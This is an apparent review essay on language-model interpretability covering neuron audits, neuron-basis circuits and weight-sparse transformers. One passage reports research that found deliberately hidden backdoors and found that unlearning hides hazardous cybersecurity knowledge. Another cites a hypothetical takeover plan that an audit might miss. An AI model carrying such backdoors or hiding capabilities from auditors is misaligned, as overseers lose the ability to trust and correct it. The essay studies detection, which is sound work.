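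Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and then to predict their activations from the descriptions. By the project's loosest measure, the descriptions explained about 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons.

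Other early studies found some patterns in how neurons behave. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on only a few neurons at a time to see how few were enough to detect a given property of the text. *Neurons in large language models* reported that many neurons in early layers respond to single tokens or short phrases, and that these neurons also remove information about the triggering token from the stream. In some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text.

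### Cats, cars and V shapes

Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the evidence is that the neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes push its activation the other way. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

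Almost any two things have something in common, so a shared property noticed afterwards proves little. The V-shape explanation is better than that, because it covers cases that "cats or cars" doesn't, such as the pool table, and excludes the dobermann.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity has a similar cause, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects, then to inputs related to the new ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

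Under recursive generalization, a neuron groups things that the network treats as similar, so an analyst can learn from the grouping. Superposition, as in the toy models, would instead group things that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related, so the grouping would reveal almost nothing about what the neuron does.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.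 If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, the smaller networks should instead have had neurons that each responded to several unrelated things.

Cammarata also reconsidered a circuit from the 2020 work in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. The researchers had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. That weakens the original case for superposition in neurons, but it doesn't show that superposition is rare in language models.

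### Counting the jobs of a neuron

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The figures depend on what counts as a separate job. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Counting those weak activations gives the neuron more jobs than counting only the strongest. The result also depends on whether "strong" means the top few percent of a neuron's activations or those above some fraction of its maximum. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because it often fires when the next word is likely to be "boat", and the tool used only the preceding text. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong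 activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata regards any single score as a rough guide.

The 1.7% and 90% figures for the share of readable neurons can't be compared directly, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. They concern different models, and the 2023 test measured whether a short description could predict a neuron's activations, not how many jobs the neuron has. Cammarata has also re-audited GPT-2 XL itself and, according to Hindustan Times, estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty is about how to judge each neuron.

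### What the strongest activations do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In the first test, setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each run raised the loss by 2.9%.

A 2.9% rise in loss is less modest than it sounds, because small differences in loss can represent a lot of training, as they did in Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition. The rise could therefore mean that the model has lost abilities that matter. The result still shows that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, which Tigges and colleagues place above the 97th percentile for positive activations and below the 3rd for negative ones.

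To find out what the strong activations do, they then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these connections into "modes", each a distinct role in the model's computation, because a neuron can play the same role in texts that look unrelated. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effect far outweighed the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. These modes are closer to computational features than to conceptual ones.

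Last, they had research agents write a description of each neuron and tested it in three ways. In the first test, a judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time. The second test removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that, the simulated values would undo about 0.006. In the third test, the agents used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

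The simulation is the most demanding of these tests because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The 95% result is less impressive, since random text is easy to tell apart from passages on a specific topic, such as Colorado. If a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the rest, there will be about 50 false alarms for each correct detection. A monitor built from the descriptions alone would be almost useless for such a neuron, but anyone who can read the activation directly doesn't need one. The descriptions help people decide which neurons to watch.

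Tigges and colleagues accept that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic", but they claim that a neuron's important activations have a few roles that a short description can cover.

### What neurons write

These audits begin with the inputs that make a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead begin with the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, and read that vector with the Jacobian lens.

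One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, though judged by its inputs alone it is a good example of polysemanticity. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap use this approach to answer three objections to neurons. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They sampled cases in which a neuron fired and checked whether it added two unrelated concepts to the stream at once. It did so in about 1% or fewer of them. This is much lower than the share of polysemantic neurons in older studies partly because it measures something else. A neuron that fires on ten unrelated topics passes the test if its vector contributes one concept each time.

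The second objection is that layers may use different directions for the same concept, so a neuron's vector in layer 10 couldn't be compared with one in layer 20. The tuned lens is part of the evidence for this, because it needs a separate map for each layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is evidence against the idea that the logit lens fails in early layers because the model later moves words to other directions. The directions could still change a little at each layer, with the changes adding up, or they could change in the few layers where meanings weren't stable.

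The third objection is that recalling a fact involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but they found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. Someone tracing the fact has to examine more neurons, but can still make sense of them.

The Jacobian lens shows only single tokens, so a neuron that adds something else, such as a grammatical relation or a line length, could look empty or seem to add the wrong thing. The 1% therefore applies only to concepts the lens can detect, and neurons could still mix these with content it can't detect.

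### Circuits built from neurons

If neurons are good units, a small set of them should be enough to explain a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B for the research organisation Transluce (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). The task was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents".

They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs, *m*. To test a circuit *C*, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and calculated

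$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m(M)* is the score difference in the intact model, and *m(∅)* is the difference when every neuron is set to its average. If these are 5 and 0, and the circuit alone gives 4.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A good circuit should score near 1, and the score difference should disappear when experimenters set the circuit's neurons, instead of all the others, to their averages.

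To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues paired each sentence *x* with a version *x′* in which the subject had the other number, such as "The parent". They gave each neuron the score

$$(v(x) - v(x'))\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where *v* is its activation. The first factor is how much the activation differs between the sentences, and the derivative is how much that activation affects the verb. Raw derivatives are unreliable in a deep network, so the researchers computed them on a simplified copy in which the attention weights, gates and normalisation factors stay fixed at their values for that sentence. They took the neurons with the highest scores and tested them in the original model.

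About 200 neurons gave almost perfect results, a very small part of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons at every token position. Neuron circuits were as sparse and as faithful as circuits built from sparse autoencoder entries. Neurons had performed badly in an earlier comparison, but Arora and colleagues found that it had wrongly used the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, which are stream coordinates, instead of the activations inside the block. Circuits made from the activations were about 100 times smaller, the kind of difference the rotation argument predicts.

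Neurons have a practical advantage over dictionaries because the analyst has nothing to train. Two analysts can't end up with different dictionaries, and there is no reconstruction error to explain. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". If that is right, some of transcoders' success comes from neurons that were already readable.

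Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example from Anthropic's attribution graphs. They found 257 neurons with high scores and selected 23 by hand because their automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in a different model with transcoders, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The selection by hand makes the circuit look tidier than it is, but the interventions are good evidence that these 23 neurons do what their labels suggest, although those on one group, "state", did not change the top answer.

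Subject-verb agreement and state capitals are easy tasks, and all these tests left the attention heads running. Like Anthropic's attribution graphs, the circuits also don't explain why a head attended where it did. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. A circuit needed about 100,000 connections among their thousand highest-scoring neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

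### Neurons as working tools

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a companion study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether neurons are useful for safety work on open models. They chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and the Jacobian lens's output for their vectors. These neurons detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with their vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

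Like autoencoder entries, individual neurons do worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. But neurons need no extra training and match much of what a trained dictionary can do, so a researcher who wants to justify a dictionary now has a stronger baseline to beat.

Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models. Fine-tuning seems to reuse functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden, such as a backdoor that changes the model's answers when a trigger appears. They then examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped to show how they hide it.

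### Larger models use more neurons per token

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense and six mixture-of-experts. It measured how many of the strongest neurons each model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the same limit Goodfire used.

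The share falls with size. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rises in every family of dense models:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
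| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A person reading one description per second would need more than three days to read the list for a single token of the largest Gemma model. Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition needed only about 205 pieces per token, though for a much smaller model and with a different accuracy requirement.

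The study's title is stronger than its data can support. The study measures how many neurons matter, while Cammarata claims that most neurons have one main function. The study's result and Cammarata's claim could both be true of a model with 286,000 readable neurons active on each token. inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

Cammarata had already argued that size can help, because larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and because each neuron that someone understands limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He expects agents to do most of the reading, and thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. This is plausible for labelling neurons, but less clear for explaining a particular answer, where someone must still decide which of the 286,000 contributions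 can be left out, and the small ones may matter together.

### How much the router contributes

Goodfire's 7.8% also covers only part of the model. According to inneratom-ai, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, and left intact a shared expert that runs on every token. If the shared expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% while staying within the limit. Both figures are higher than 7.8%, but the model is still sparse.

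The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only legal text to one expert, a neuron in that expert that fires on every long word would seem to be a neuron for legal terms. inneratom-ai tested this in two other mixture-of-experts models by grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which means that much of their apparent selectivity in those models comes from how the tokens are grouped.

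They haven't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Researchers disagree about what routers generally sort by. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites studies in which experts are active in several subject areas, and others that link routing to token identity or to the geometry of the residual stream.

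The routing objection matters less if the aim is to understand the model as it runs, because the neuron never receives the tokens that the router sends elsewhere. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) proposes sparse routing as a way to make a model's own units interpretable. The objection matters more for the claim that neurons in general are clean, because routing would then account for part of the cleanness. Cammarata reports that dense and expert models look about the same in his audits, and Qwen3-32B is dense, so routing can't explain the 90%.

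### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda mainly objects that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, who called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Other researchers still assume that polysemantic neurons are common. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, call polysemanticity widespread and argue that writing one explanation in a single pass can't capture neurons with several concepts. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into narrower subunits. In its examples from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, one neuron responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method divided them into 24, 19 and 24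 subunits. Some subunits seemed to have clearer roles, such as responding to sports scores or cell biology.

These three neurons come from a very small model. According to Cammarata, small models have coarser neurons, so these three aren't a direct counterexample to an audit of Qwen3-32B. The third neuron casts more doubt on label scores, because its automated description scored 0.93 even though the neuron responds to both mathematics and everyday prose. A description can evidently predict when a neuron fires even if the neuron doesn't have a single function.

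Cammarata would probably reply that when a neuron gets two unrelated labels, it often means that nobody has found the right concept yet. He describes a neuron in a frontier model that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded characters in web addresses and on some Bengali text. The pattern looked arbitrary until he decoded the strings, translated the Bengali and found more "pr" words. A comment under the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point with an example from physics. Someone who had never heard of entropy might see a gauge rise both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and conclude that it measures two unrelated things.

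This defence is reasonable for any one neuron, but no evidence could refute it if an auditor may always keep looking for a broader concept. A broad concept is useful only if it predicts something new, as "V shape" does for pool tables. Simulation is the best check of this so far, and the 73% that Tigges and colleagues recovered is encouraging but incomplete.

### Rare inputs and missing parts

Nanda also doubts that an audit of neurons could guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects fires together with one for socks as part of a plan to take over the world. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, an audit could miss a dangerous combination that nobody had thought to check.

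An audit also depends on the text that researchers used. One of the older objections that Shone and Dunlap list is that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset. Goodfire's corpus of 10 billion tokens is large for this research, but it would have about a 90% chance of missing a mode that appears once in 100 billion tokens. Dictionaries and probes have the same limitation, but neurons have one advantage, because the list of units is complete even when the descriptions aren't. An auditor can watch a neuron for activations that don't fit its description, whereas a dictionary may have no entry for a rare feature.

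*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* argues that neither neurons nor learned features are good basic units, because a good unit should explain the model's activity accurately and stay clear when the text changes. It derives its own units for Gemma and Llama models and reports that they are more accurate, more stable and easier to match to single ideas. Using these units would bring back the extra training step that researchers who study neurons hope to avoid.

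### Readable neurons and a crowded stream

If most neurons have one distinct job, superposition in the stream becomes more likely. A typical 50-layer model has about 200 neurons for each dimension of the stream, so even if only a tenth of them wrote different features, there would be 20 features per dimension. Cammarata argues that individual neurons don't mix unrelated things, but that would not reduce this crowding in the stream.

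It would therefore be as hard as before to work out which features a stream vector contains from the vector alone. Someone with the whole model can record what each neuron wrote and calculate how much each write contributed to either of the weighted sums in a later neuron. This calculation is exact for a single run if the normalisation factor is held fixed, but it returns hundreds of thousands of contributions, most of them tiny, along with those of the attention heads.

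## Training experiments with sparse weights

Dictionaries, lenses and neuron audits are all applied to models trained in the ordinary way. A poor result could therefore be due to the tool, the unconstrained training or a task that needs a tangled computation. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a model under a constraint that should make it readable and comparing it with an ordinary one.

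### Matching a constrained model with an ordinary one

A sparse model and the dense model it is compared with have to match in some respect, because a weak model may be easy to read only because it does very little. If they have the same loss and the sparse one is easier to read, then that level of performance didn't require a tangled computation. If they have the same training compute, the difference in loss shows how much the sparsity constraint hurts performance. The two comparisons can favor different models, since a readable model might need a hundred times as much training to reach the same loss.

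Sparse models are usually wider than dense ones, and width alone might make neurons easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), an experiment with sparse activations, therefore used two dense controls, one with the same loss and one with the same width.

These experiments can identify a cause because the researcher changes the model and keeps the data the same. The drawback is that the results directly describe only the models in the experiment, which researchers study to learn about other models.

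### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Training starts with a dense model, and the share of weights kept falls steadily over the first half of the run. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still calculates an update for it. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

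Most of the models have eight layers and a stream of width 2,048, and read up to 256 tokens at a time. They were trained on Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues also added a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the few remaining weights didn't have to store these patterns.

In a dense model of width 4,096 with 16,384 neurons in each layer, every neuron reads from and writes to all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a neuron reads about four coordinates and writes to about four, so about 16 neurons per layer read a given coordinate and about 16 write to it. An analyst can therefore follow a coordinate from the components that set it to the components that use it.

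The rotation argument also fails under the sparsity constraint, because rotating the stream would mix each nonzero weight into thousands of others, and the weights would no longer be sparse. The coordinates are therefore no longer arbitrary, so it is reasonable to ask what each one means.

The rule applies to the weights, so the stream vector can still be dense. Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the values each time a layer reads from or writes to the stream. They found that the stream's kurtosis rose as they made the weights sparser, which suggests that the stream becomes sparser without a rule requiring it.

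### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues measured readability with 20 small tasks they wrote, in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` comes next.

They then looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do each task. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to a stream coordinate. The edges are the non-zero weights between them. For example, a neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

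The search gives each node a switch. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. An optimiser adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k$$

where *k* is the number of nodes left on and λ sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token, whereas Anthropic's attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

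Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges at any given task loss. When the researchers switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed. By these tests, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

### How a sparse model closes a string

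The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The prompts contain a string that opens with either `("` or `('`, and the model must finish it with `")` or `')`.

The computation starts with two neurons in the first feed-forward block. One detects quotes and is positive on both opening tokens. The other classifies the quote type and is positive on `("` and negative on `('`. Each writes its result to the stream at the position of the opening quote.

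An attention head in layer 10 then carries the answer to the end of the string. It uses the quote detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head always attends to quotes, whatever the text. Suppose the opening quote gets a score of 6 and each of 50 other tokens gets a score of 0. After the softmax, the quote receives about 89% of the attention, because *e*⁶ is about 403 and the other tokens add up to 50. The head's output is then close to the classifier's value at the quote. It is written to coordinate 83 of the stream, where a positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

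The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them, so they can't be doing much else. Gao and colleagues looked at the value the head writes to coordinate 83 on ordinary training text. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They warn that they picked this example and that not every node is so clean.

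### A circuit that predicts a mistake

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head gives equal weight to every token so far and averages a value that marks opening brackets. A later head predicts a double bracket if the average exceeds a threshold.

Because the model averages over all the tokens so far to detect nested lists, its failures can be predicted. With 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1, so a threshold between them works. In a nested list of 200 tokens, the two opening brackets give an average of only 0.01, so the model should wrongly predict a single closing bracket. Gao and colleagues found that it did, and that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before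 it.

This is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the failures occurred in the complete model and on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. But the circuit is messier than the string one. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components the researchers left out of their description have 1,217 more. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without already having the task in mind. They spent roughly a day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, which they had chosen because the circuits seemed simple.

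### Width and cost

Making the weights sparser while keeping the model the same size gives smaller circuits but a worse loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and a better loss. The wider model can do everything the narrower one can, and its non-zero weights can go in more places. Each neuron and coordinate also has fewer connections. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. More training data improved the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

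Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in both training and use, as a dense model of similar ability, mostly because of hardware. A graphics processor multiplies matrices quickly by moving large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its dense matrix units and about 60 trillion in its other units. Training is even harder to speed up, because the calculation that decides which weights to keep is a product of two dense matrices. The researchers think better software could help, but that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

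The comparison at equal loss shows that the tangle in a dense model isn't necessary for its loss, but the tangle may well be how the model reaches that loss with so little compute. This fits the theory of computing with crowded features, in which an untangled network would be hundreds of times wider without needing many more weights. The extra compute also makes it unlikely that anyone will pretrain a frontier model with sparse weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short forum post from the same project, describes a "terrible cost" and treats the need to train a new model as a downside worth accepting because the circuits are so clean. Mack and colleagues put the training compute of their Parity Transformer, which makes activations sparse instead of weights, at 8 to 14 times that of a dense model.

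### Bridges to a dense model

For this reason, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model with the same number of layers, and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention and feed-forward block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's stream vector into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

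The bridges are trained to translate accurately. Hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other are also trained to match the dense model's predictions. Each hybrid crosses only once because there are far too many combinations of crossings to train them all.

In a test with four-layer models, the researchers gave both models a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's coordinate for quote type to its value for a single-quoted string, then passed the change through the decoder into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit to a coordinate for lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except` made the dense model more likely to end the line `return True` with a colon, though the effect was weaker.

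These edits show that the dense model has a direction for the type of quote and that the sparse model can help to find it, though a probe trained on the dense model alone might have found it too. The edits don't show that the dense model computes the type of quote in the same steps, because two networks can pass through similar states but compute each state from the previous one differently. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also report that the two kinds of model predict the same tokens poorly, but some tokens are inherently hard to predict, so this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The bracket mistake is stronger evidence, because the two models are unlikely to make such an unusual mistake for unrelated reasons.

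### Does the pruned circuit describe the model?

The circuits may be small partly because the tasks are easy, since choosing between two kinds of quotation mark shouldn't take much machinery in any model. The dense control needed larger circuits for the same tasks, so their easiness is probably not the whole explanation. But nobody knows whether the 16-fold advantage would hold on difficult tasks, and Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if all goes well.

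The method used to find circuits may be a bigger problem. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. This held on two language tasks, but on a third, predicting question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task with "she" and "he". There was no reason for the full model to contain such a circuit, so the search must have put one together from parts that do something else.

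Pruning changed the role of some nodes. One responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned circuit. In another circuit, a head that attended strongly to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over the sentence after pruning.

The search failed most clearly on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names in the search's examples always had different genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second rule, which gives the wrong answer when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it can't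 have been relying on that rule. Barez and colleagues list agreement between random seeds among the tests that an explanation should pass, and these circuits fail it.

A commenter on Drori's post, who works on decomposing weights, explains how a search can produce such results. Some parts of a model cancel each other out, so switching off only one of them changes the answer. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find a combination to switch off that gives almost any output. The commenter suggests letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with pieces of weight matrices. The commenter also suspects, but has not checked, that circuits made of ordinary neurons have the same weakness.

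Drori's circuits differ slightly from OpenAI's. Drori set discarded nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though with averages the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. Drori also sees the results as evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. That seems right, and a better test is whether a circuit predicts how the full model will fail, as the bracket circuit did. But the 16-fold figure rests on a similar search across all 20 tasks, and only three circuits were inspected closely by hand. The comparison needs repeating with a search that can't score well by finding unfaithful circuits.

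### Reading weights one at a time

A sparse model can also be tested without choosing tasks or searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is `import` or `from`".

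To check a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage from switching it off, while switching it on everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of all tokens and keep working on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model | 15% |
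| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The difference is large and appeared at every level of importance the researchers compared. It supports the claim that sparse training itself makes the parts of a model easier to read. For example, one neuron that responds to numbers had separate input weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

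Still, 85% of the surviving weights in the best model have no reliable rule. The rules mostly check for particular tokens, so weights that depend on meaning may fail the test even if a person could describe them. A rule also only predicts when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivial to interpret, which would make most of a sparse model readable. I wouldn't count those, since adding zeros to any model would then make it count as more readable.

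### Starting from a trained model

Work since Gao and colleagues' paper has done little to reduce the compute needed to train a model with only one in 1,000 weights nonzero. Drori's code runs about three times faster than OpenAI's, which is useful but small compared with the 100 times more compute that sparse training needs than dense training. Other researchers avoid the problem by starting from a dense model.

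Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of *A*, together with the matching row of *B*, forms a unit that reads a limited set of inputs and writes to a limited set of outputs. Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the remaining non-zero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained from scratch with sparse weights and the same number of non-zero values. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

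The saving is smaller than it looks, because the conversion starts from a model that had already been trained. More importantly, about 68% of the weights in both models were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest model. If the remaining weights are spread evenly, a unit in one of the feed-forward output matrices has nearly 1,000 connections, while the four main components of the string circuit had 41 in total. The converted model's circuits were about as good as the sparse model's on two tasks and better on two others, but nobody has shown that units with so many connections can be read as easily as OpenAI's.

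*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a narrower change, which makes a trained model's attention sparse while preserving its original loss. The paper finds that fewer heads and connections then take part in a given task. The method does not cover the feed-forward blocks, and the paper does not settle whether sparsity from the start of training would give different circuits.

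Removing weights after training doesn't always make a model's decisions simpler. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image-recognition transformer, trained it further to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 kinds of object. These circuits had about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, than the dense model's, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. A typical circuit in the dense model contained 15% of the model's nodes, and the circuits in the sparse models contained slightly more, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

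That is a reason to be cautious about the 16-fold figure, which also counts connections. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on most tasks, which suggests that training with sparse weights does more than reduce the number of connections. But those counts came from the same search that could find a circuit for a nonsense task. Zhang's search has two safeguards that Drori's main experiments lacked. It requires the circuits being compared to reproduce their models equally well, and it stops the normalisation step from amplifying the few nodes that remain. Nobody has yet applied both safeguards to language models trained with sparse weights from the start.

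## Training experiments with sparse activations

Researchers can also keep a model's weights dense and make its activations sparse. They build a large dictionary of directions into the network and let only a few entries per token pass from each layer to the next computation. This is similar to the rule in a TopK sparse autoencoder, but here the model learns to predict text under this rule.

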